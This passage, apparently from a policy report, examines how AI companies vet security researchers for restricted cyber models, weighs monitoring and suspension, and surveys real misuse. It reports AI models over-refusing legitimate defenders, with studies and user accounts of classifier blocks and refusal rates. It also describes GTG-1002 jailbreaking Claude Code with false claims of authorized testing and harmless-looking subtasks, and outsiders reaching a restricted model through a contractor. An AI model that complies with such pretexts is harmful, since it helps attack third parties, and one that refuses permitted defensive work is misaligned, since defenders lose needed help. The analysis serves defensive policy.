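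Anthropic therefore requires data retention for everyone in its programme, except organisations that already have an exemption for its Fable or Mythos models. OpenAI's Daybreak approval does not include zero data retention, which is a separate arrangement. A project with zero data retention can use GPT-6 Cyber only after setting up a substitute called Private Safety Processing.

Retention can conflict with the testing firm's duty of confidentiality to the bank, because the AI company's stored copy gives intruders another place to steal details of the bank's unfixed flaws. Anthropic's exemption allows use without retention only for internal work, so the firm probably could not rely on it when testing a client. If the bank had an exemption, its own red team could rely on it.

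Removing the bank's name and addresses from prompts would protect the client, but it would also remove the evidence that the firm is attacking the right systems. A state-linked group could send the same anonymous prompts about a different bank.

Through a service called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations keep the data in cloud storage that they control. This could satisfy many banks, since the data would stay under their contracts and in a region they choose. But a hostile customer would then control the evidence of its own misuse. The arrangement will work as a safeguard only if Anthropic can read the data when it has reason to and the customer cannot delete or change it unnoticed.

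An AI company could also keep a short log and delete the rest. After each request, software would record the tester, the time, the technique and whether the target was on the approved list. The log would reveal little about the bank and would be enough to spot most departures in the table. However, if the software labelled a request wrongly, nobody could check the original request, which is a serious weakness when the monitor misses a fifth of difficult cases. A reasonable compromise would be to keep full records during the test and for a few weeks afterwards, then only the log.

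### Responding to a departure

OpenAI may respond to a risky account by monitoring it more closely, blocking more of its requests, restricting its cyber capabilities, or suspending or banning it. It looks for signs of malicious intent and for patterns of escalation, such as repeated attempts to chain exploits. Anthropic reserves the right to review, narrow or withdraw access at any time if it sees activity that violates its policies. Neither company explains which conduct leads to which response. A sensible scale for the bank test would be as follows.

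| Response | What might prompt it |
|---|---|
| Query | The testers work through a weekend, or ask about a bank server that isn't on the list |
| Narrow | They ask for an exploit against that unlisted server, and the bank has not yet confirmed it |
| Suspend | An account attacks a server outside the bank, or seems to be in someone else's hands |
| Ban | The firm invented its permission, or knowingly attacked someone without it |
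| Notify victims or police | The records suggest that an attack on a real system has happened or is about to |

On the cautious estimate from the previous section, the odds that the testing firm is hostile are 1 to 4,950. Suppose that 30% of hostile customers and 1% of legitimate ones would at some point seek an exploit for a client's unlisted server. Hostile customers are then 30 times as likely to make the request, so it raises the odds to 1 to 165. That is too high for exploit development, which has a limit of 1 to 1,000, but acceptable for Defense Access, which has a limit of 1 to 100. The company should therefore call the bank and limit the firm to Defense Access in the meantime. If the bank confirms that it added the server and forgot to report it, the company should restore the firm's access the same day.

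An attack on a server outside the bank is much stronger evidence. If only 0.1% of legitimate customers would ever do this, the ratio is 300 and the odds are about 1 to 17, which is too high for either level. The company should suspend the account before asking questions, because it cannot take back an exploit. The firm may still be innocent if a tester mistyped an address or a thief took over the account. The reviewer should call the director on the number already in the profile, since a thief could be reading messages sent to the account.

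Suspension can itself cause harm. A firm suspended halfway through a test may have left tools on the bank's server and need its earlier conversations to find and remove them. A suspended customer should still be able to read its earlier work but not make new requests. The AI company should also tell the bank's named official that the test has stopped.

Suspending one tester, rather than the whole firm, is often enough. OpenAI lets businesses that serve many people through its developer interface attach an identifier to each user's requests, so that it can act against one user without affecting the others. An approved firm that gives each tester a separate account gives the AI company the same option. If testers shared an account and one of them attacked the wrong server, they would all lose access and nobody could tell who had done it.

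When the evidence is too weak for a suspension, OpenAI can apply Astra's stricter refusals for higher-risk accounts and monitor more of their activity. OpenAI warns that its checks may slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including long tasks that have little to do with security. An approved firm should therefore be able to find out that its access has changed and ask a person to review the change. Otherwise, its testers may think the model is broken when it starts refusing more requests.

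### Telling victims and the police

Banning an account does not protect anyone its user has already attacked. If the records show a working exploit for another bank's server, that bank needs to know which flaw the attacker used, on which server and when. Guru and colleagues write that Anthropic regularly shares technical indicators, attackers' techniques and the results of its investigations with partners in government and industry. Such sharing helps defenders in general, but it is not a promise to warn each victim.

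The AI company can warn a victim on weaker evidence than it would need for a report to the police, because a warning need not accuse anyone. It could say that someone appears to have attacked the login server at 02:10 on Tuesday, without naming the customer. The other bank could check its own logs in an hour. If the alarm was false, the bank would have lost little, and the testing firm's reputation would be intact.

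If the server might belong to the testing firm's client, the reviewer should call the official named in the profile before sending such a warning, because the warning could reveal a secret test. If that official doesn't know about the attack, the bank's defenders need to know at once.

A report to the police names a suspect, so it needs stronger evidence, such as a fake letter of authorization or stolen customer records in the prompts. Before closing the account, the company should preserve the relevant records, including any due for scheduled deletion. It should also record how it linked the account to the attack and how confident it is in that link, so that investigators can test the conclusion.

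## Hostile actors who pass as security researchers

The unknown firm in the bank example is fictional, but real attackers have told most of the same lies. Some invented a purpose, a company or a name. Others worked in security, so they had less to lie about.

### A false claim of purpose

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code, its programming tool, to break into other organisations' networks. Anthropic called the group GTG-1002 and concluded that the Chinese state sponsored it. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

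Anthropic trains Claude to refuse such work, so the operators pretended to be doing defensive tests for legitimate security firms. In Anthropic's full report, they claimed to be the firms' employees, but in its shorter summary, they told Claude that it was the employee. They made the claim only to Claude, which had no way to check it. They also split each attack into small tasks that looked ordinary on their own, such as scanning a network or checking whether a password worked.

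Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from scanning a network to attacking it. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw, exploiting it and exploring the network behind it, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the attack. Claude also produced false information, including passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check its output.

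Anthropic eventually detected the attack because it was sustained. At the attack's peak, the group sent thousands of requests, often several a second, which no human team could have typed. Anthropic then spent ten days mapping the campaign and banned accounts as it found them. This appears to be the campaign that scored 100 out of 100 for risk in Anthropic's later study of banned accounts.

*Anthropic Cyberattack Report Sparks Controversy* collects outside criticism of Anthropic's report. Anthropic did not name the victims, explain how it detected the attack or show how it linked the group to China. Independent researchers also doubted that AI agents could carry out multi-step attacks without human input, and pointed out that the group used familiar open-source tools.

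Later tests have removed the doubt about ability. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke through a well-secured simulated network in every completed run, without human help. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards.

The complaint about evidence is still valid. Outsiders cannot check the 80–90% figure, which Anthropic estimated from the speed, volume and pattern of requests. Anthropic also corrected its summary, which first gave the speed as thousands of requests per second. It has since published more about other groups. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) includes internet addresses and other technical traces that defenders can look for, and Microsoft had already described some of the methods that one of those groups used.

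### Which current checks would have stopped GTG-1002

Suppose the same group tried again under the rules of late 2026.

| Check | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on public models | Would block much of the exploit work, whatever the operators said about their employer, but might miss small tasks that look harmless |
| Identity check | Little, because a state can issue a genuine passport in a false name |
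| Evidence of a track record | Would stop a bare claim to work for a security firm, but a single CVE credit could satisfy Anthropic |
| Ownership rule | Would exclude a firm with visible Chinese owners, but not one that hid them |
| Confirmation from the target | Would stop the attack, assuming none of the 30 organisations had agreed to a test |
| Comparing targets with the profile | Would reveal the first attack on an organisation outside the agreed scope |
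| Monitoring speed and volume | Caught the group in 2025, but only after the campaign was under way |

The main improvement is that a claim typed into a conversation should no longer be enough to get relaxed safeguards. The group would have to repeat its story to a reviewer, who can call the firm it names. Asking the target whether it authorized the test would be the most decisive check, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI publishes a rule that requires this for every test.

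The group might also avoid applying. Anthropic's 2026 report covers cyber operations between December 2025 and August 2026, all of which used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos, its more capable and more heavily guarded models. The safeguards may have worked, or attackers may have found the other models good enough. Anthropic may also have failed to detect some misuse.

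### Companies that pretended to test security

FIN7, a criminal group that stole payment card data from American businesses, ran a sham security company called Combi Security. When the US Justice Department announced charges against three alleged leading members in 2018, it said the group had used the company to look legitimate and recruit hackers. Combi Security claimed to offer penetration testing, and its website listed several of FIN7's US victims among its clients. In 2021, the threat intelligence firm Gemini Advisory linked FIN7 to a second sham company, Bastion Secure, which advertised jobs for IT specialists.

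These companies deceived job applicants as well as outsiders, so a recruit may be honest, hold a real certificate and believe that the employer has permission for its tests. That recruit would pass an identity check and answer a reviewer's questions sincerely. A reviewer who confirms that a company employs two certified testers therefore learns little about the people who direct them.

A front company like FIN7's Combi Security could probably meet Anthropic's requirements for a small testing firm by waiting a year, putting up a website, hiring two certified testers and writing its own redacted report. It would have much more trouble if the reviewer picked a name from its client list, found the phone number independently and made a call that, in Combi's case, might have reached one of FIN7's victims.

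### Real professionals who also attacked

In 2025, US prosecutors charged two men from the cybersecurity industry over a series of ransomware attacks. One had managed responses to cyberattacks, and the other had negotiated with ransomware gangs on behalf of victims. Both pleaded guilty that December. According to the Justice Department, they and a third man from the same industry attacked several US organisations in 2023 and extorted about $1.2 million from one of them.

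Hostile actors who really work in security can pass every check on identity, employment and skill without lying, and their employers may deserve approval. Comparing each tester's targets with the agreed tests could still catch them after approval. An employee could avoid this by using another model at home, but would then lose the relaxed safeguards granted to the employer.

Some attackers are just entering the security profession. Anthropic's 2026 report describes a Chinese-speaking group, probably based in Changsha, that targeted roughly 50 organisations. Two of its operators were undergraduates. One had interned at a Chinese security company and was interviewing at another for a job in offensive operations. Besides carrying out intrusions, the group searched security products for flaws, found several previously unknown ones, and tested them in its own laboratory.

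That half of the work would look like legitimate research to a reviewer, and the group could have earned a CVE credit by reporting one of the flaws. The skill shown in an operation was also a poor guide to who was behind it, because Anthropic found a lone hacktivist, several criminals and a Russian espionage operator all running campaigns that would have needed skilled teams a year earlier.

Payments for reporting flaws can mislead a reviewer too. A criminal whom Anthropic linked to ShinyHunters, a data theft and extortion group, claimed to have collected bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that he had also broken into and extorted. If the claim is true, a bounty platform could confirm both payments. A reviewer who relies on bounties should therefore ask the companies that paid them whether the finder behaved well throughout. Two payments should also count for much less than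 the six-year record of the independent researcher in the earlier example.

### Borrowed names and stolen accounts

North Korean workers have taken remote technology jobs abroad under false or stolen identities, and much of their pay goes to the state. Anthropic (2025) reported that some used Claude to prepare for interviews and then to do the work. This matters for vetting because an AI company checks the employer but usually relies on the employer to check its staff.

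Relying on a customer's own background checks can fail even when the customer is a security company. In 2024 KnowBe4, which trains businesses to recognise deception, said it had hired a North Korean worker as a software engineer after four video interviews. He passed the company's background check by using a real American's identity. KnowBe4 noticed only when the laptop it had sent him began loading malicious software. Anthropic requires an attestation about background checks for Red Team Access, and KnowBe4 could have made it truthfully.

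Company laptops and approved internet addresses don't solve the problem either. In 2025, a US court sentenced an Arizona woman to eight and a half years in prison for helping North Korean workers get jobs at more than 300 US companies. She kept the companies' laptops at her home so that the workers appeared to be in the United States. A testing firm could reduce the risk by meeting each named tester in person to check their identity document and hand over their security key. That would be reasonable for the four people testing a bank's security, but expensive for a large workforce.

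A criminal can also trick a real person into passing the identity check. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking group, GTG-50020, that sent people to imitation verification websites. The fake site relayed everything to the real one, so the victim completed the real check with their own document, and the group kept the signed-in session. Liveness detection would not help, because the person on camera was alive and was the document's rightful holder.

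An AI company could block this trick by requiring applicants to sign in with a physical security key before the identity check, since the key would not work through the imitation site.

Stealing an account that has already passed vetting is simpler than posing as a researcher. ShinyHunters associates broke into one organisation, took its API key for an AI service, and used the key for about three weeks to attack others. A French-speaking hacktivist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys and mixed the requests with the rightful owners' traffic. The seven-day limit on keys under Anthropic's Defense Access would have given the ShinyHunters associates a week at most, and the coming ban on keys will close this route for approved work.

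### Outsiders who reached a restricted model

The best-known breach of restricted access in 2026 involved Anthropic's Mythos Preview. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that a handful of people in a private online chat got into the model on the day Anthropic announced it. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group used that person's access and information from an earlier leak to guess where the model was. According to Bloomberg, the group had not used the model for cyberattacks, but had used it continuously for about two weeks and still had access.

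Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a supplier's systems. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* adds that the company had found no evidence that its core systems were affected. Anthropic does not appear to have published its findings, so the details still come mainly from Bloomberg's reporting.

Anthropic had chosen its customers carefully, but the group in this case came in through a supplier and didn't have to deceive a reviewer. An AI company therefore needs to apply the same controls to contractors and outside testers as to customers. Keeping a model's location secret is a weak control. The service should check every request against a list of approved accounts, so that guessing the address isn't enough to gain access.

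Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes David Lindner, a security executive at Contrast Security, who considered a leak almost inevitable because thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access. The arithmetic supports him. If each of 3,000 people with access had a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaking it in a year, the chance of at least one leak would be about 26%. Anthropic now limits Red Team Access to 75 people per organisation, but 40 organisations at that limit would still have 3,000 users in total. Lindner also concluded that China must already have obtained the model, which is possible, but the chat group's success is not evidence of it.

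GTG-50020, a criminal group, attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days. It tried more than a dozen ways to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, and all of them failed. Anthropic reports that other groups have tried to reach restricted models through suppliers, evaluators and trusted access programmes.

No AI company has publicly confirmed that an approved customer used a restricted cyber model to attack someone. But the programmes are only months old, and companies have an interest in keeping such a case quiet.

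### What a refused attacker can use instead

An attacker who fails every check can download an open-weight model. Its developer cannot monitor its use, withdraw it or stop users from removing its safeguards. The checks are therefore more useful the further open-weight models lag behind the restricted ones in capability.

AISI, the UK institute, measures how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by comparing them with earlier closed models that perform about as well on cyber tasks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Barry, writing for the research group Epoch AI, reached a similar figure with a different measure in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. AISI published its latest comparison, *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably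 to Claude Mythos 5*, in December 2026.

| Open-weight model | Closed models with similar results | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) on short tasks, Opus 4.5 (November 2025) on simulated network attacks | 4 to 7 months |
| GLM-5.3 | The best closed models of 6 to 7 months earlier, on Epoch AI's cyber index | 6 to 7 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, October 2026, downloadable from November | Mythos 5 (June 2026) on three simulated networks | 4 months to release, 5 to download |

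These models have improved quickly. In July, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested an earlier Kimi model on 41 flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. The model never managed to run code of its own choice, the most serious outcome, while the best US models did so on an average of 20 flaws. But it completed a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not prevent it from trying. Four months later, its successor matched a model from the class that Anthropic had judged in April to be too dangerous for general release.

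The closed models have also improved. Neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 completed AISI's hardest simulated network, which GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved every time. An attacker who is refused today can therefore get a model roughly as capable as the best one from June, but not the best one from November. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind, one that matches GPT-6 Cyber would arrive between March and June 2027, after the bank's test ends on 5 February.

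That forecast is rough. AISI warned that the July lag did not show whether open models would reproduce the large jumps that closed models made in April. The simulated networks it used in July had no defenders watching for intruders, so the results are better evidence of what a model can do to an undefended system than of what it would do to a bank. Cost is unlikely to deter attackers. At the developers' advertised prices, AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model, compared with $85 for the closed models they most resembled.

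### What the delay is worth

OpenAI argues for wide access partly on the grounds that attackers who are refused one model will turn to another. Lawfare's *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* goes further, arguing that these abilities can no longer be reserved for well-meaning users. That is true of older abilities, but delaying attackers' access to newer ones by a few months can still matter. A bank that finds a flaw in December and fixes it in January is safe from an attacker who couldn't have found it until March.

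The delay created by restricting access helps only those who use it. O'Shei (2026) argues in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk* that restricted access gives large companies a head start but leaves behind the volunteers who maintain the open-source software those companies depend on. Anthropic's free scanning service for open-source projects addresses part of this problem, but someone still has to write, check and distribute the fixes.

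Others think the danger was smaller than the AI companies suggested. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, had argued that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos Preview had leaked in April. He expected attacks to speed up but not to become a different order of threat, and noted that little had visibly changed a month after GLM-5.3, which he considered equally capable, became available to download. After a rush of critical vulnerability disclosures that people called "Black October", Lambert largely kept his view but admitted that he was nervous about it. The quiet month was weak evidence for his view, because espionage can go unnoticed for much longer.

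Lambert argues more convincingly that an exploit is only one step in an attack. Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could copy files from the computer of anyone who opened it in Firefox. An attacker would still have had to get the right people to visit the page before Mozilla fixed the flaw.

Displacement also changes the earlier approval rule, which limited the odds of hostility to 1 to 1,000 when one hostile customer did 1,000 times as much harm as one legitimate customer did good. If an open-weight model would let a refused attacker do 80% of that harm anyway, approval adds only 200 units of harm. The testing firm can use the open-weight model too, and if it could do half its work that way, approval adds only half a unit of benefit. The limit then becomes 1 to 400. The approved group in the earlier example, at about 1 to 940, would now pass. The unknown firm, at 10 to 1 in favour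 of hostility, would still fail by a wide margin.

The limit would not change if both customers could replace the same share of the restricted model's value. An AI company should therefore relax its checks on an older model only when attackers can replace it more easily than honest testers can. For example, a bank might forbid its testers to use a Chinese open-weight model, while the state-linked group would have no such rule. The original limit still applies to a new model with no open-weight equivalent.

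Refusing a hostile customer can also leave AI companies unable to see its attacks. Anthropic could warn GTG-1002's victims because the group ran its attacks through Anthropic's service. If the group had used an open-weight model on its own machines, no AI company would have seen the requests, and the victims would have had to discover the intrusions themselves. This is a reason to share what investigations reveal about attackers' methods, so that defenders can recognise those methods whichever model the attackers use. The risk of losing sight of an attacker is a poor reason to approve a suspicious customer, because any exploits the customer obtained would still work after the company had finished watching it.

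## What vetting costs legitimate researchers

Legitimate users, like attackers, sometimes turn to open-weight models after a refusal. In November 2026, a software engineer asked Claude Code to look for easy security improvements in his own product. It found a flaw that needed a one-line fix, and then Anthropic's safeguards stopped the work. His blog post, *Fuck your AI safeguards* (./techtipsy, 2026), says that to get an exemption he would have to wait several working days, let his prompts be stored, have his identity document checked, and risk being rejected at the end. *Claudes Cyber-Schutz bremst Security-Arbeit* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the engineer finished the job with the open-weight model GLM-5.3 on a server in the EU.

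Cornelißen points out that Anthropic's usage policy allows people to test systems they own, and that a block does not in itself mean the user broke a rule. But the classifier is triggered by requests that look like an attack, and it has no way to determine who owns the code. This is one man's experience, and he did not say which Claude model he used. His post received more than 500 points on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, so the complaint was evidently familiar to readers there.

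### How often models refuse defenders

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studied how three models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, responded to 2,390 requests from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams protect live systems against professional attackers. All the requests were legitimate. Software counted an answer as a refusal if it contained phrases such as "I'm unable to".

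| Requests | Share refused |
|---|---|
| All | 12.2% |
| Without attack terms such as "exploit" or "payload" | 11.2% |
| With attack terms | 30.5% |
| Without a statement of authorization | 11.6% |
| With a statement of authorization | 21.8% |
| With attack terms but no statement of authorization | 28.7% |
| With both | 50.0% |

Claude refused most often (19.5%) and Llama least often (6.6%). The models refused 43.8% of requests to harden a system against attack and 34.3% of requests to analyse malicious software, but no requests about reading logs.

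Models refused more often when students said their work was authorized, for example by writing "I'm on the blue team". This could be because students mentioned their role mainly when asking for something risky, so Campbell and colleagues rewrote the requests to remove the statement and keep the technical content. Refusals fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. The statement probably increased refusals, but the size of the effect is uncertain because models can answer differently on a second attempt, and the paper does not report resending the original requests for comparison. Its one published example of a rewrite also changed other words.

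The software also overcounted refusals. In a sample of 200 answers, it found refusals in 50%, while human readers found them in 35%. Correcting all the requests by the same proportion would lower the overall refusal rate from 12.2% to about 8.5%. This correction is rough because the sample had a far higher share of refusals than the full set.

Even an 8.5% refusal rate would be a serious problem for an AI agent. A person can rephrase a refused question, but an agent may fail without anyone noticing. If an agent responding to an attack had to make ten such requests and refusals were independent, it would have a 59% chance of being refused at least once (1 − 0.915¹⁰).

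A typed claim of authorization deserves some distrust, because GTG-1002 made much the same claim to Claude. Campbell and colleagues suggest that models may have learned to associate such claims with jailbreaks. Defenders therefore need proof of permission that an attacker cannot copy into a prompt. For them, the best argument for vetting is that an approved account can provide that proof.

Evidence from newer models is less specific to cybersecurity. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) tested Claude Opus 5 on OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless requests that look harmful. A separate classifier blocked 17.4% of them, and the model refused another 6.2%. On an easier set, the classifier blocked 4% and the model refused another 4%. The classifier caused about three-quarters of the refusals on the harder set, so relaxing it for approved customers could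 prevent many of those refusals without retraining the model. Nobody has published a comparable test of what approved defenders experience.

### Researchers' reports from 2026

Helton, a red teamer, triggered Anthropic's safeguards in April when he asked about new settings for git hooks, small programs that run automatically when a programmer saves or shares code. Anthropic approved him a few days later. The newsletter AppSec Santa (2026) describes a researcher whom Anthropic blocked in the morning and approved within three hours.

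Sebastian van de Meer, who reports flaws to their owners in his spare time, was not planning anything offensive when the safeguards interrupted him in September. He explains in *Anthropic Cyber Verification Program* (2026) that the classifiers examine everything the model reads, including files and search results, so a user can trigger a block without typing anything suspicious. He had also been blocked while tracing the cause of a software crash. A weaker model took over, with a notice that the safeguards sometimes flag work unrelated to cybersecurity. He still supports the safeguards and says he would have worried more if they did not exist.

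Companies that look for security flaws professionally have complained too. *Хочешь проверить эксплойт — сначала докажи ИИ, что не злодей* (Antipov, 2026) summarises interviews by the news site TechCrunch in July. Some researchers said that the same request could get a full answer one day and a refusal another, even after vetting. Chris Anley of the security company NCC Group said that testers try to exploit a suspected flaw to find out whether it can be reached and whether it matters only in a rare configuration. An employee of a smartphone component maker without trusted access said the model stopped working as soon as it detected a security task. Other researchers were less troubled because they used AI only for preparation, such as explaining unfamiliar code.

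A refusal hurts defenders most during an attack. Cisco Talos' *The safety penalty* reports that when Hugging Face's usual cloud model refused to help investigate the July break-in, staff switched to the open-weight GLM-5.2, which delayed the response. Hugging Face could switch because its business is hosting such models, but a hospital or small bank probably could not.

Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat research group, advises organisations to measure how often their models refuse requests. It also suggests using software that automatically passes refused requests to a model the organisation controls. This would help a bank's incident team, but the bank would then have to stop its staff from misusing the second model.

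The AI companies accept that their safeguards make mistakes. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* calls making them both strong and precise enough "a major challenge". Most of these reports predate the wider programme Anthropic opened in October, which may have helped many of the people who complained. It did not help the engineer who objected in November to the application terms as much as to the block.

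### Researchers without a company behind them

Anthropic and OpenAI normally limit individuals to the lowest level of access, however good their record. The case for this limit is that an independent researcher has no colleague to notice misuse and no administrator who can suspend her account. But a company could make exceptions without much danger, such as allowing a researcher with years of confirmed reports to develop exploits for one bug bounty target whose owner has published permission.

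Registering a business might not solve her problem. Anthropic's route for smaller testing firms requires two certified testers, so someone who works alone cannot use it. A recent CVE credit in her firm's name would let her use the other route, but she would still have to attest to controls designed for organisations, such as background checks on staff. The smaller-firm route does help a two-person company that has traded for a year, because it does not require a famous client or an expensive accreditation.

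AppSec Santa concluded from early approvals that public work linked to an organisation, such as published research, CVEs and conference talks, seemed to count most. This would suit consultants, who publish to attract clients, but a hospital administrator who has spent ten years fixing flaws that her employer forbids her to discuss would have little public work to cite.

Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude* describes the application as free, but applicants need a paid plan or other paid access to the models. Anthropic charges extra for Mythos models on the cheaper Pro plan. OpenAI also requires individuals to have a paid plan, two secure ways to sign in and a physical security key. These costs are small for a consultant in London but take a much larger share of a student's income in Lagos.

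Researchers in some places cannot get access even with money and a good record. OpenAI does not offer Daybreak in every region and says it cannot approve accounts for which the programme is unavailable. Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* reports that OpenAI had already introduced sanctions screening with Persona. Refusing an honest developer in a sanctioned country can also hurt people elsewhere, because the developer may maintain code that banks around the world use, and flaws in that code endanger all of them.

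Students' access can depend on their age and their university. OpenAI requires individual applicants to be at least 18, which excludes younger teenagers who enter security competitions. Anthropic lets universities apply as organisations, so a university could arrange Defense Access for a security course. Otherwise, each student has to apply individually.

Open-source maintainers have more support. They can apply for Defense Access as individuals, or use Anthropic's free scanning service if they only need help finding flaws. In August, Anthropic announced $35 million in credits for organisations that help secure open-source software, after $4 million in direct donations to open-source security groups. It is starting with a small number of larger grants, so a volunteer who maintains a little-known library may benefit from the credits only if one of those organisations chooses to work on it.

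### What applicants have to reveal

Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that OpenAI's check for individuals covers a government identity document, know-your-customer checks and signals such as the health of the applicant's device. Persona, which holds the document images for Anthropic, also runs this check. Approved customers then accept closer monitoring of their work. LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026) describes Anthropic's programme as increased surveillance in exchange for access without the usual filters.

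Companies that handle identity documents have failed to secure them before. In 2024, the news site 404 Media reported that AU10TIX, an identity verification company, had left an administrator's login details exposed online for more than a year. In 2025, the chat platform Discord said that attackers who broke into a supplier's system might have seen identity documents belonging to about 70,000 users. Neither case involved Persona. But a researcher whose documents are stolen cannot change her face or date of birth as she could a password. If her work exposes criminals, they may also want the address on her driving licence.

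The people affected by the Discord breach had sent their documents to appeal decisions about their age. An AI company's reviewers may likewise need images of an applicant's documents to correct a mistaken rejection, but deleting the images promptly protects the applicant. The company could delete them after the appeal deadline and keep only the result, the date and the type of document. It should also store that record separately from the list of people with relaxed safeguards, because a state-linked group could use the list to choose whose account to steal.

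Researchers may be even more worried about their prompts. Antipov notes that an unknown vulnerability can be worth hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars. Paolo Stagno of Crowdfense, a company that buys exploits, said his colleagues used cloud models mainly to understand how software works, but looked for flaws and wrote exploits with models on their own machines. AI companies cannot win back customers like these with vetting that requires the company to keep their prompts. Cornelißen advises businesses to involve their data protection and security staff before accepting that condition.

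Some researchers publish only under a pseudonym, perhaps because their government or a company they have embarrassed might retaliate. Their best evidence of legitimate work is under that pseudonym, but the identity check verifies their legal name. Anthropic wants the name on the evidence to match the applicant's, so these researchers could have to either reveal that the pseudonym is theirs or apply without that evidence.

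A reviewer could confirm the connection by sending her a random code to post from the pseudonymous account. The AI company would then know both names, but the public would not. For someone in real danger, it would be better if a bug bounty platform that already knows her identity vouched for her record. The AI company would learn less about her, but it would have to trust the platform's checks and be able to reach her through the platform if something went wrong.

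### A company that sets the rules and sells the service

Anthropic and OpenAI decide what counts as evidence, which customers have enough of it, and whether those customers later break the rules. Anthropic says it may withdraw access "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. A company needs the power to suspend an account immediately, but it doesn't need to make the final decision alone or hide its reasons from an honest customer.

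Both companies also sell security services. Claude Security scans a customer's code with Mythos 5 and suggests fixes. OpenAI's Daybreak plugin includes a feature for authorized security assessments, which are similar to what the testing firm in the bank example sells. To use Claude for the bank, the firm has to tell Anthropic how its service runs and what clients receive, which a competitor would find useful. The firm cannot withdraw the application after submitting it.

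There is no public evidence that either company has rejected a rival for commercial reasons or copied an idea from an application. Both have reasons to approve security firms, which pay for the models and can bring in more customers. *Anthropic rolls out program for 'long-term commitment' to secure critical infrastructure* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Anthropic is combining its models and engineers with the expertise of cybersecurity companies. A small firm might worry more about losing to one of those partners than to Anthropic. The AI companies could reduce both concerns by keeping applications away from their sales and product teams and letting an auditor confirm the separation.

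### Disputing a decision

In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, an applicant passed Persona's check, but OpenAI replied that either it could not verify their identity or the account was ineligible. Support said it could not find out what was wrong or pass the case on. Anthropic had approved the same person immediately.

An existing member describes a similar problem in *Trusted Access for Cyber Failed Verification after Persona verification*. The member's work account could not use the account protection that OpenAI was about to require, so Support suggested a personal account. The new account passed Persona's check but still failed verification for Trusted Access. OpenAI's limit of one verified account per person might explain this, but OpenAI did not say so in its message.

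Verification may also fail for trivial reasons. In *Issue with ID/Passport Verification for TAC*, Alenezi, a certified bug bounty hunter, reports that his document check kept failing and restarting. Another user had trouble on Windows and Android but not on an Apple device. Posts like these cannot show how common such failures are, because people who get through without trouble seldom write about it.

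| Problem | Anthropic | OpenAI | Independent appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected application | Apply again after seven days, ideally with stronger evidence | Try again if the system offers another attempt. Support cannot override the decision or explain the checks behind it. | Someone outside the company examines the evidence and the reason |
| Mistaken block after approval | Check the settings, then report a suspected false positive | Send Support the error and a redacted description of the task | Someone outside the company looks at repeated blocks that it has not fixed |
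| Withdrawn access | The company may withdraw access at its discretion | Correct any problem with the plan or security settings and reapply, or follow the notice | Someone outside the company checks whether the customer broke the rule |

Fintable's *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026) reproduces a September approval email that gives the route for reporting false positives. That route helps customers who already have approval, but not rejected applicants.

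Applying again works well for someone who forgot a document, but it does little for someone whose reviewer misread a good document, because the same evidence may fail the same process again. Applicants who aren't told why they were rejected also have to guess what stronger evidence would be. The earlier arithmetic suggested that most rejected applicants may be honest, so many people could be in this position.

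An independent appeal could start with a second reviewer inside the company and go to an outside panel only if the dispute continued. British bank customers can already take complaints to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which is separate from the banks. The panel would need security experts who could see confidential evidence, such as a match with a hacking group's internet addresses, without revealing it to the applicant. It could order the company to review the case again and give reasons, but the company would keep the final decision on access to its most dangerous models. Letting the panel force a company to give someone an exploit-writing model would be hard to justify, since the panel would not face the consequences of a mistake.

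### What a fair process would publish

OpenAI has said how many organisations it approved but not how many applied, so outsiders can't calculate an approval rate. Both companies should publish that rate separately for individuals, small firms and large organisations, and by region where the numbers are large enough to protect applicants' privacy. A low rate for individuals would give the company a reason to check those rejections for mistakes, though it would not prove unfairness, because individuals may have weaker evidence.

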